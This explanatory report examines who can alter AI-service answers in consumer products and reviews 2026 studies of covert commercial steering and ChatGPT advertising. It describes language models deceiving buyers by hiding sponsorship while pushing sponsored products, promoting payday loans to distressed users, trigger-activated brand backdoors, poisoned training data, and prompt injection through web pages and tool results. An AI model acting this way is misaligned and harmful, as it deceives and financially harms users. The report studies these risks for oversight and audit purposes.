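# Oversight and output integrity for AI language services built into everyday products

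## How an AI language service reaches a product, and who can alter its answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing how probable each possible next piece is from everything written so far. Training a good one costs more than most companies can spend, so shops, banks, clinics and software makers rent one instead. Their product sends each user's question over the internet to a company that runs a model, then shows the answer that comes back. It may appear as a help window in an app, a summary above search results or a writing aid. Several companies handle the question and the answer on the way, and each can change them. The user usually cannot tell when this happens, and often the product's maker cannot either.

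"Provider" means any company that runs part of the service: the developer that trained the model, the cloud company that hosts it, a reseller, or the maker of the product. The maker of the product is also the "integrator", because it builds another company's model into something of its own. (Drafts of United States federal contract terms define such roles more finely.)

### One question, step by step

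Suppose a shop that sells household appliances has put an assistant into its app, and a customer asks which washing machine under €600 is the quietest. This kind of arrangement is ordinary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's machines, while a third adds the safety filters and specialist knowledge.

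The question first reaches the shop's app, which can reword it and attach the customer's past purchases, location and usual spending before sending it on. The customer sees only the original words in the chat window, not what the app sent.

Next the app adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing these instructions, describes the system prompt as the main way developers turn a general model into a specific product. The shop's system prompt might tell the model to be friendly, to discuss only household appliances and to quote prices from the catalogue. It might also contain the line "where two machines are close, recommend our own brand", and the customer's chat window would look the same.

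The shop is one of several parties that can write such instructions. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a recipe app. The model's developer instructs the model to act as a helpful assistant, the app's maker adds that it should provide healthy recipes, and a user who asks "What should I cook?" gets healthy dishes without having asked for them. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call these layers of instructions the "prompt stack". The developer's baseline rules come first, the integrator's instructions second and the user's wishes last, and the model should follow the higher level when they conflict. The parties cannot fully see one another's instructions, so the shop knows what it has told the model about its own brand but not whether the developer has added an instruction of its own at a higher level.

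Companies have good reasons to keep system prompts private. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy makes attacks harder and protects design work from competitors. But a system prompt is the easiest part of the chain to alter because it is plain text that a provider can rewrite at short notice, as changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok showed.

The model's training data cannot include this morning's stock list, so the assistant relies on retrieval. Software searches a collection of documents, picks the passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input with the question. The shop controls the search of its own catalogue. If the assistant also searches the web, the company that runs that search controls the results, and it can leave out an unfavourable test report or rank a manufacturer's brochure first. The model may then accurately summarise a biased selection of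 sources.

The sources listed under an answer give little protection against this. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited shopping advice from AI services. The auditors could see part of the process through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. A search returned about 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three. The auditors could not establish whether the other pages influenced the answer, and providers do not fully document how the search selects pages.

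Routing is the choice of which model handles a request, and on whose machines. A provider may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one, and some resellers only pass requests on to other hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on verifying which model is answering, describes how a provider that controls routing can serve the model the customer pays for, a degraded copy (for example, one that stores its numbers less precisely), or a cheaper model, and can switch among them between requests. Other software may also sit between the shop and the model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for attaching signed evidence to answers, describes layers that fill in defaults, rewrite prompts, inject policy instructions and remove parts of the output.

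When the model then generates its answer, the developer's training matters more than anything the shop has written. A developer could train the model to prefer certain brands, and could make the preference appear only when a particular phrase comes up, so that ordinary testing misses it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse variant, in which a malicious employee slips examples that teach the preference into the training data and deletes them once training is over.

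The company operating the model can also intervene while it runs. A model converts its input into numbers, layer after layer, before it produces each piece of text, and whoever controls the machine can alter those numbers. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, did this with three models that anyone can download. They made each model choose a side on contested questions, then measured how the numbers differed between requests that matched its choice and requests that went against it. When they shifted the numbers in the direction opposite to that difference, the advice reversed in two of the three models. An inspector who read only the system prompt would not detect this kind of change.

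Providers usually pass the finished text through filters to block abuse or remove private data. They could make any other edit at the same point. Jin and colleagues describe how a provider could, for example, send a stored reply without running the model, or alter a response to steer the customer's later decisions. Last, the shop's app displays the answer and controls which machine gets a photograph, what comes first and where the "buy" button goes.

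This chain is short by industry standards. The reference system in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) combines 48 open-source projects. For regulators, the consequence described in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) is that a product becomes difficult to audit from end to end when several organisations contribute to it.

### Covert manipulation and output integrity

Covert manipulation means steering users toward ends that are not their own by means hidden from them. The definition draws mainly on *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence. In that account, the manipulator intentionally affects a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

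The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence: nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people still call them manipulation. The definition is therefore probably too narrow for manipulation in general, but that does little harm when it is applied to language services. If an assistant nags, the customer or a court can read it in the transcript, and the hard problem for oversight is influence that leaves no such trace.

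The shop's case also differs slightly from the philosophers' definition, because the secret line about its own brand needs no psychological trick. It works because the customer relies on the assistant and cannot check it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm, but it is often unclear whether anyone intended a trained model's bias. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences they measured between models to training, "deliberately or not". A bias that nobody chose looks like a defect if nobody has noticed it, but comes much closer to manipulation if the provider has measured it and keeps quiet.

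Output integrity is a property of the answer: it came from the declared model, instructions and sources, and nobody altered it in an undeclared way. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, put the core of the idea in one line:

Output = Program(Input)

Input is the customer's question, Program is the AI system as the provider describes it, and Output is the text that arrives. Integrity fails if the text is anything other than what that system produced from that question. Integrity does not guarantee that the answer is true. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a technical check can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

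A service can have output integrity and still manipulate its users. If the shop declares its whole system prompt to an inspector, including the line that promotes its own brand, but tells its customers nothing, every answer matches the declaration and the customers are still steered. Conversely, a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model to save money breaks output integrity, though it may have no interest in which washing machine anyone buys.

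Several other things can produce a bad or unwelcome answer, and they call for different remedies.

Factual error is the most common problem. Lin and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that made up a refund policy; a tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. If the shop's assistant says a machine makes 48 decibels when it makes 58, that is also a factual error, provided such mistakes affect all brands equally. If the mistakes consistently favour the shop's own brand, they need another explanation.

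*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) links persuasion to reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, and manipulation to hidden intentions or appeals that bypass such scrutiny. A banner reading "our own brand, 20% off this week" is persuasion because customers can weigh the offer and know who is making it.

Announced safety rules may frustrate a user without deceiving anyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, describes hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on the models can override, such as one against helping someone make a bomb. If the shop has published a rule against explaining how to defeat a washing machine's door lock in mid-spin, its assistant openly overrides the customer's wish when it refuses to explain.

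Attacks by outsiders come closest to covert manipulation in their effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, which gets a model to violate its safety policies, from prompt injection, which gets it to treat attacker-controlled text as instructions. For example, a manufacturer could hide a sentence on its product page telling AI models to rank its machine first. If a shop's AI assistant followed that instruction, customers would receive the same bad advice as if the shop had arranged it. But the shop would want to find and stop the attack, whereas a provider that steers its own customers has a reason to let the manipulation continue.

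### Why one customer cannot detect steering

A customer can recognise steering only by comparing the answer with the one the same service would have given without it, and nobody ever sees that unsteered answer.

Repeating a question is of limited help in detecting tampering, because models vary their answers anyway. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to several services, three times each. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of products that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. ChatGPT averaged 0.178. Two lists of five products would score 0.11 if they shared one product and 0.25 if they shared two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, since the method counted two spellings of the same phone as two phones, but a changed recommendation is still no sign of tampering. Part of the variation is deliberate, because services normally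 pick each next piece of text partly at random. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, cites experiments in which some variation remained even with that randomness set to zero.

A customer cannot reliably tell from one answer whether a shop has steered its assistant toward its own brand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unsteered assistant would name the shop's own brand first in 30% of its answers and a steered one in 45%. That difference is large for the shop's sales, but a customer would often see the own brand first with either assistant. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), telling the two apart takes about 160 answers from each. The customer has one answer and no unsteered assistant to compare it with.

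The customer could ask the assistant about its instructions, but some system prompts include instructions to decline such requests, and Neumann and colleagues conclude that what a model reports about its own prompt is unreliable. The customer could also test the model through the developer interface, but the service behind it may not behave like the consumer product. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's developer interface, typically a fraction of a second apart, the two shared on average only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes a similar case about scores on standard tests.

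The shop is better placed than its customers to notice if the answers drift, since it can send thousands of questions and keep the replies, but it still cannot see the cause. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, describe how the company running a model knows every step it carried out, while its paying customer sees only the request, the final output and whatever the company chooses to report. They assume no malice, only a profit motive and a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

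### Disclosure, logging, technical proof and outside audit

Four kinds of measure could narrow this gap. Under disclosure, the provider tells users, business customers or a regulator which models, instructions, sources and payments shape its answers. Under logging, it records requests, settings and answers as they occur, so that someone can reconstruct a disputed answer. Technical proof uses cryptography or special hardware to let an outsider check a particular claim about how an answer was produced. In an outside audit, an independent party tests the service or examines its inner workings and reports what it finds.

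Providers resist full disclosure, which would expose every internal step. According to Sun and colleagues, they object that the raw record is long and confusing, would help competitors copy the system, and would limit the provider's freedom to change components. Lin and colleagues propose a compromise for system prompts, in which independent auditors review the text before release and publish a certificate, but the text stays confidential.

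How useful any such measure is depends on the case. If the shop's assistant has been pushing the shop's own brand, one has to ask what the shop hid, which parties along the chain could have noticed, what the measure would have proved, and whom the customer must still trust once it is in place. Even with a cryptographic signature that ties a request to its answer, as in Guan's scheme, the customer must trust the company that signs, because a dishonest company's signature proves only that the company signed.

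## The 2026 shopping experiments: what covert promotion does to buyers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that measured how many customers follow a shopping assistant's advice when the shop has secretly told it to favour certain products. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis beforehand. The 2,012 participants were people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chat assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

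Internally, software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books suited participants no better than the others on average, and people choosing without any steering would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The researchers compared five conditions:

- Search placement: the search page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
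- Chat placement: the assistant showed sponsored books first, also without a label, but with their ordinary catalogue descriptions.
- Active persuasion: the system prompt told the model to push sponsored books strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
- Persuasion with a warning and labels: the model pushed just as hard, but participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of them.
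- Concealed persuasion: the system prompt also told the model to avoid raising suspicion, for instance by keeping all descriptions about equally long.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book, before debriefing | Kept the book, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
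| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from a search page to a chat window made little difference by itself, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could easily be chance. Instructing the model to persuade added 34 percentage points over chat placement alone, so roughly one buyer in three took a sponsored book because of what the model wrote. The five models did not differ significantly.

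Concealment reduced sales of sponsored books, but the subtler assistant still changed the choice of about one buyer in seven compared with chat placement.

### What the buyers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books the assistant seemed to favour. A participant's detection score was the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

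Under active persuasion, 22.3% of participants noticed a bias, and about 80% of the books they named as sponsored were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the average score of 17.9%, which is therefore lower than the share who noticed a bias. The score also doesn't exactly match the share who correctly identified the promotion, because someone who saw three sponsored books and named only one still got full marks.

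On the search page, which serves as a baseline, 11.7% of participants reported bias, but their picks were hardly better than guesses. Some people apparently answer yes to a question about bias whatever they have seen. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, although those participants usually named the right books.

The labelled condition is harder to interpret. About 60% of participants who were warned and saw labels said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the assistant's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias, in which case the detection score understates what they understood.

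### What an auditor could have noticed

The persuasion was much easier to see across many conversations than within one. Salvi and colleagues had three language models code the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books, and checked the coding against human judgements. Under active persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. These descriptions were also 67 words longer on average, but outright fabrication was rare.

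Hedging about the books that weren't sponsored, with caveats and small warnings, was the strongest predictor of a sponsored sale. The next strongest was describing those books in flat, unappealing terms. Both predicted sales better than praise for the sponsored book did. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. A buyer who reads a lukewarm sentence about a novel never sees the glowing paragraph the model would have written if that novel had been sponsored.

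An auditor with the conversations and the list of sponsored books could find this pattern quickly, and even faster with the system prompt, which stated the instruction plainly. The concealed version would take more conversations to detect, because the gap in length shrank to 29 words and the flat descriptions of rivals mostly disappeared. Without the list, the auditor could not separate the descriptions of sponsored books from the others and compare them.

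An integrator that checks only whether the assistant still answers well would probably miss covert promotion. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of advertising in chatbots, reports that instructing a model to serve advertisements lowered its scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

### From free e-books to real purchases

These results may not fully carry over to real shops, because the stakes were low. Participants were not spending their own money, and after choosing a book they could exchange it for one dollar. The books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40, yet more than 60% of participants took the dollar in every condition. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Most participants did not much want the book they had picked, and people are easier to steer when they care little about the choice.

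The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Among the 404 participants in the active persuasion condition, 26 now gave up the book for the dollar and 5 went the other way, which lowered the share keeping the book from 37.6% to 32.4%. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had produced "genuine conviction", since people mostly stood by the choices they had been steered to. But the 26 were about one in six of those who had first kept the book, a fair share to change their minds over a dollar. Those who stood by their choice may equally have done so because several of the five books on offer would have suited them, and the keep-or-cash choice cannot separate that explanation from conviction.

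Other features of the design probably inflated the effect. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which buyers can usually do. They also told the models, in both conditions that hid the sponsorship, that participants had consented to deception. A model might resist more without that reassurance, though a dishonest shop could tell its model the same thing. But the effect could also be larger in practice, because a real advertiser would match products to the customer instead of drawing them at random, and people may trust an assistant they have used for months more than one they met eleven minutes ago.

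In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. The participants it steered were clearly worse off, which can't be said of the book buyers. Paid human advisers also swayed participants, but significantly less.

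The largest remaining gap is between an instruction to persuade and what companies actually do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of advertising in AI assistants, reports that the advertisements now on the market are mostly labelled and visually separate from the answer. It found no public documentation of a working system that auctions sponsored passages inside the generated text. So the 61.2% is not an estimate of what today's chatbot advertisements do. It applies better to a shop that puts a private line about its own brand in its system prompt. Such a line is not an advertising product and would not appear in advertising documentation.

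### Whether models do what a sponsor wants

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a suggestion instead of an order like the one Salvi and colleagues used. The system prompt described a flight-booking site with commission agreements and suggested that the assistant prioritize the sponsoring airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. Because the prompt only suggested favoring sponsors, a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying it.

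Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 48.6% of the time to poorer customers.

When the customer asked to book a flight with a particular unsponsored airline, every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in these replies, but on average 65% of them did not disclose the sponsorship.

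The most disturbing test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models shown recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can evidently receive a sponsor's instruction and still not recommend a harmful product.

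Telling the model to serve only the customer worked at least partly for many models. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, it usually backfired, often raising the share of sponsored recommendations above 90%. Regulators who find this instruction in a system prompt should therefore still test what the assistant recommends.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on twelve models: ten with downloadable weights, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the two OpenAI models in 53%. The study also varied the commission and the customer's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model followed the hint when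 the customer could afford the flight, largely regardless of how much the site would earn.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because another language model classified the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three different models judge the same thousand replies, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. An early run had given 4.7% because of a technical limit on the judge's output. It still seems safe to believe that models often comply, but a regulator who wanted to set a permitted maximum would first have to specify which judge to use.

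### What a user can do by asking differently

Maier and colleagues also tested four short additions to the customer's message, each no longer than about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The most effective was a request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero in the two from OpenAI. The choice of judge barely changed this result. Asking the assistant to drop its role and act as an independent adviser worked much less well, reducing sponsored recommendations only to 20.1% in the downloadable models.

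For GPT-4o, an operator's system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer lowered the rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table lowered it to zero.

The paper's title overstates the table's role. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which in this experiment was the unsponsored one. Another request, with that rule but no table, reduced the rate to 2.4%. Much of the effect may come from models obeying a clear criterion when the customer supplies one. This helps with flights, where many people do want the cheapest option. It helps less with novels, or with a washing machine that has to be quiet and reliable as well as cheap.

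The request also worked because the model already had both flights. If the operator's search had left out the cheaper one, a neutral table would have left it out too.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products, where they think neither educated users nor comparison sites will help. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promotion. The researchers estimated the error at below 2% after checking 30 replies, a small sample for that estimate. They tested the four requests only on flights, so their claim that a similar request would fail with loans is untested. They support it with the reasonable point that someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around. They also call safety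 training the only available control, overlooking the simpler option of forbidding operators to accept such sponsors.

Maier and colleagues would like schools to teach people to ask for comparisons, which would take little effort. This leaves a gap in protection against covert steering, because people have to suspect the assistant before they bother to ask, and nearly four in five buyers in the active persuasion condition had not noticed any steering.

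### Are "Sponsored" labels worth having?

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a warning and labels would reduce the share of buyers choosing sponsored books. The share fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference may be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so a useful effect remains possible. Even a 15.2-point reduction would leave about 46% of buyers choosing a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the assistant described all books neutrally. The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled conditions is also slightly less reliable because the labelled one ran about three weeks later, with different participants.

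Greubel and colleagues found something similar with money. Their chatbot influenced participants no less when they learned that it was provided by a bank with an interest in the outcome.

The label may have so little effect because it appears only beside the sponsored book, while much of the steering seems to happen in what the assistant writes about the other four. In some conversations, the model even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

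There is still a good case for keeping labels. They raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, and buyers who object to paid recommendations can act on that knowledge even if most do not. Regulators can also check for labels easily. Wu and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, already treats rankings as deceptive when they look objective but secretly depend on payment. A screenshot and a payment record can establish that a label was missing, while proving that an assistant's descriptions were slanted takes hundreds of conversations and a statistical argument.

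Labels may also improve the design of advertisements. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, showed people the same answer with the same advertisement in different positions. People liked the advertisement best late inside the answer when it was unlabelled, but preferred it after the answer when it was labelled, and said they would be most likely to click on the labelled version there too. A company that has to label its advertisements thus has less reason to bury them in the text. However, these are stated preferences and do not show that anyone was better protected.

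If regulators require labels, the software that displays the answer should attach them, as it did in the bookshop. The models that Wu and colleagues tested usually did not disclose the sponsorship on their own.

The bookshop results support a stronger rule, which is to prevent sponsors from influencing the text. When sponsored books were placed first but described neutrally, buyers chose them barely more often than chance. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims and having independent auditors examine system prompts and the models' behaviour. The corresponding commitment is answer independence, which means that paid content has no effect on the text of the answer. OpenAI has promised this for ChatGPT, but customers can't tell from a label whether the company is keeping its promise.

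## Advertising in ChatGPT: the promise that ads do not affect answers

On January 16, 2026, more than three weeks before the first ad appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive for applications, made the promise in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also promised that ads would always be clearly labeled and separate from the answer. It would keep conversations private from advertisers, never sell them user data, and always offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads. During the upcoming test, no ads would appear near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health, mental health or politics, or in accounts whose users were known or predicted to be under 18.

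Users can see on their screens whether ads are labeled and kept separate from answers, but they cannot see whether ads affect the answers, because that depends on how OpenAI's systems produce text.

### How OpenAI chooses an ad

The test began on February 9 for logged-in adults in the United States who used the free tier or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. At launch, the system matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Users on the free tier could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

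In October OpenAI described in more detail how ChatGPT selects ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a customised language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the steps. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. The language model then nominates candidates. Filters remove those that break the rules, duplicate another ad or have run out of budget, and an auction, not the model, sets the placement and price. The ad appears below the answer, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

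OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. Auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score, and the ad with the highest result wins. In an invented example, a meal-kit company bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a credit-card company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The results are 2.4 and 2.0, so the meal kit wins. It pays $2.50 a click, the least it needed to match the runner-up, because 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0.

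Information about the conversation therefore flows constantly into the ad system, but answer independence requires that nothing flow back. On the OpenAI podcast, the executive Assad Awan called ads "visually and technically separate" from answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. The October description supports this. EconoTimes reports that the ad services, models and code are separate, so a failure on the advertising side does not delay a reply. If that is accurate, the model can write its answer without receiving the auction result. That makes the crudest kind of influence unlikely, though ads could still affect answers more slowly.

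OpenAI's privacy promise does not stop advertisers from learning something about the people who click their ads. Advertisers do not see chats and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. But they can give the system "context hints" describing the conversations they want to appear in, and they can put a tracking code in the link. For example, a law firm that asks to appear in conversations about divorce learns something about anyone whose click carries that campaign's code. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and says it has guardrails against very narrow targeting.

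### What changed between February and October

In February OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a chat, it would first show the most relevant one. In May it introduced per-click bidding and a self-service tool for buying ads (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By August 31 most campaigns either paid per click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisers could also use custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually lists of people they already know, and add code to their websites that reports purchases to OpenAI. These changes don't break the January promises, but OpenAI now earns more when users act on an ad, so it has more to gain from conversations that leave them inclined to buy.

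The business also grew quickly. Ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. On August 31 OpenAI opened self-service ad buying in India, the Middle East, North Africa and Europe, where the European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion. Maier and colleagues cite a reported rate of about $100 million six weeks into the pilot. In October the programme covered 89 countries.

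The rules on topics are harder to follow. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported on August 12 that OpenAI now accepts some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. Two weeks later, when ads were about to start in India, the company still said they would not appear alongside health, mental health or politics (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). The two positions can be reconciled because the first concerns what companies may advertise and the second concerns which conversations may carry an ad. A vitamin seller's ad, for example, could appear under a chat about breakfast. But a user who remembers the January announcement would probably not expect health ads at all.

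OpenAI has also begun to change where ads appear. In October it confirmed a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). This was consistent with its January announcement, which had said only that ads would start at the bottom of answers. In the same announcement, OpenAI described possible future ads that users could question directly before buying. If OpenAI builds them, someone will have to decide whether the replies count as part of the ad or as ChatGPT's answers, because the promise covers only the answers.

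### What outsiders have measured

The main academic study is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on August 5, 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa presented the work for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), where they ask who sees the ads on the free and low-cost tiers.

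The researchers ran a "sock puppet audit", in which they posed as ordinary users. They created 91 accounts to represent people from different income and racial groups, based on neighbourhood data, and put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations. They received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three per hundred conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

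ChatGPT showed more ads to accounts from poorer neighbourhoods. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with about 2% lower odds of seeing an ad, which compounds to a reduction of more than half over a difference of $50,000. The researchers could not say why. Possible causes include advertisers' targeting, the value the system puts on different audiences, and differences among the simulated conversations. The study found no significant link with race, but the researchers thought their sample was too small to settle the matter.

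The study supports OpenAI's promise to keep ads visibly separate from the text of answers. It measured who received ads and from which advertisers, so it would not have detected a slanted answer with a clearly separated ad underneath.

Marketing firms have run larger tests with more commercially oriented questions. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* draws on more than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories between May 21 and June 8. Search Engine Land reported that SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, found ads on 25.94% of over 50,000 commercial prompts in 20 subject areas. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the academic one.

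SE Ranking's own account, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, comes closest to addressing whether ads influence answers. In 96.37% of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is mildly reassuring, because a company that sold places in its answers would presumably cite its advertisers more often. But the figure has no baseline. Travel answers might cite Booking.com, which accounted for 62.57% of the travel ads, whether or not it advertises, so a fair comparison would require knowing how often ChatGPT cited it before it bought ads. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the topic, and those advertisers were never likely to be cited. An answer can also favour a company without citing its website, for instance by describing its rivals in the flat terms that worked well in the bookshop experiments.

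SE Ranking also found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. Ads evidently appeared on "News & Politics" prompts too, since it reports how many ads in that category were off-topic. Whether these ads breach the topic limits depends on the prompts. A marketing firm may class a question about electric toothbrushes as healthcare, while OpenAI's filter may cover only illness. Still, with ads on so many healthcare prompts, OpenAI ought to publish the definition its filter uses.

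Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that visibility in ChatGPT began to shift for the agency's clients on December 1, 2025, and calls this "a smoking gun". The shift is weak evidence of paid influence on answers. OpenAI often changes its models and its search, and the agency had no control group of answers that the ad business could not have affected. The first ads also did not run until February 9, 2026, so there was no campaign in December for an answer to favour. At most, OpenAI might have been preparing the product for advertising, which is a different accusation and would need internal documents to support it.

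None of these projects compared ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without an ad campaign running. As a result, there is now decent public evidence about where ads appear in ChatGPT but almost none about whether they affect its answers.

### Three ways the promise could fail

Ads would most obviously affect answers if the ad system supplied some of the model's input, for example by adding a sponsored product to its instructions or to the pages it reads before answering. Ads could also enter the input from outside OpenAI. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Some of these servers put ads in the results they return, which the model reads as part of its input. It confirmed 101,363 server addresses and measured the ads among their tool results. An assistant that relies on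 such a tool could repeat a sponsor's message even if its developer kept its own ad business entirely separate.

To rule this out, auditors would need to see everything that enters the model before it answers and know which other systems are allowed to add to that input. They could also buy an ad campaign containing a phrase that exists nowhere else, then search the recorded inputs for it. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, its ad-review software visits the pages that ads link to, so auditors should ask whether copies of those pages ever reach the search system that ChatGPT uses for its answers.

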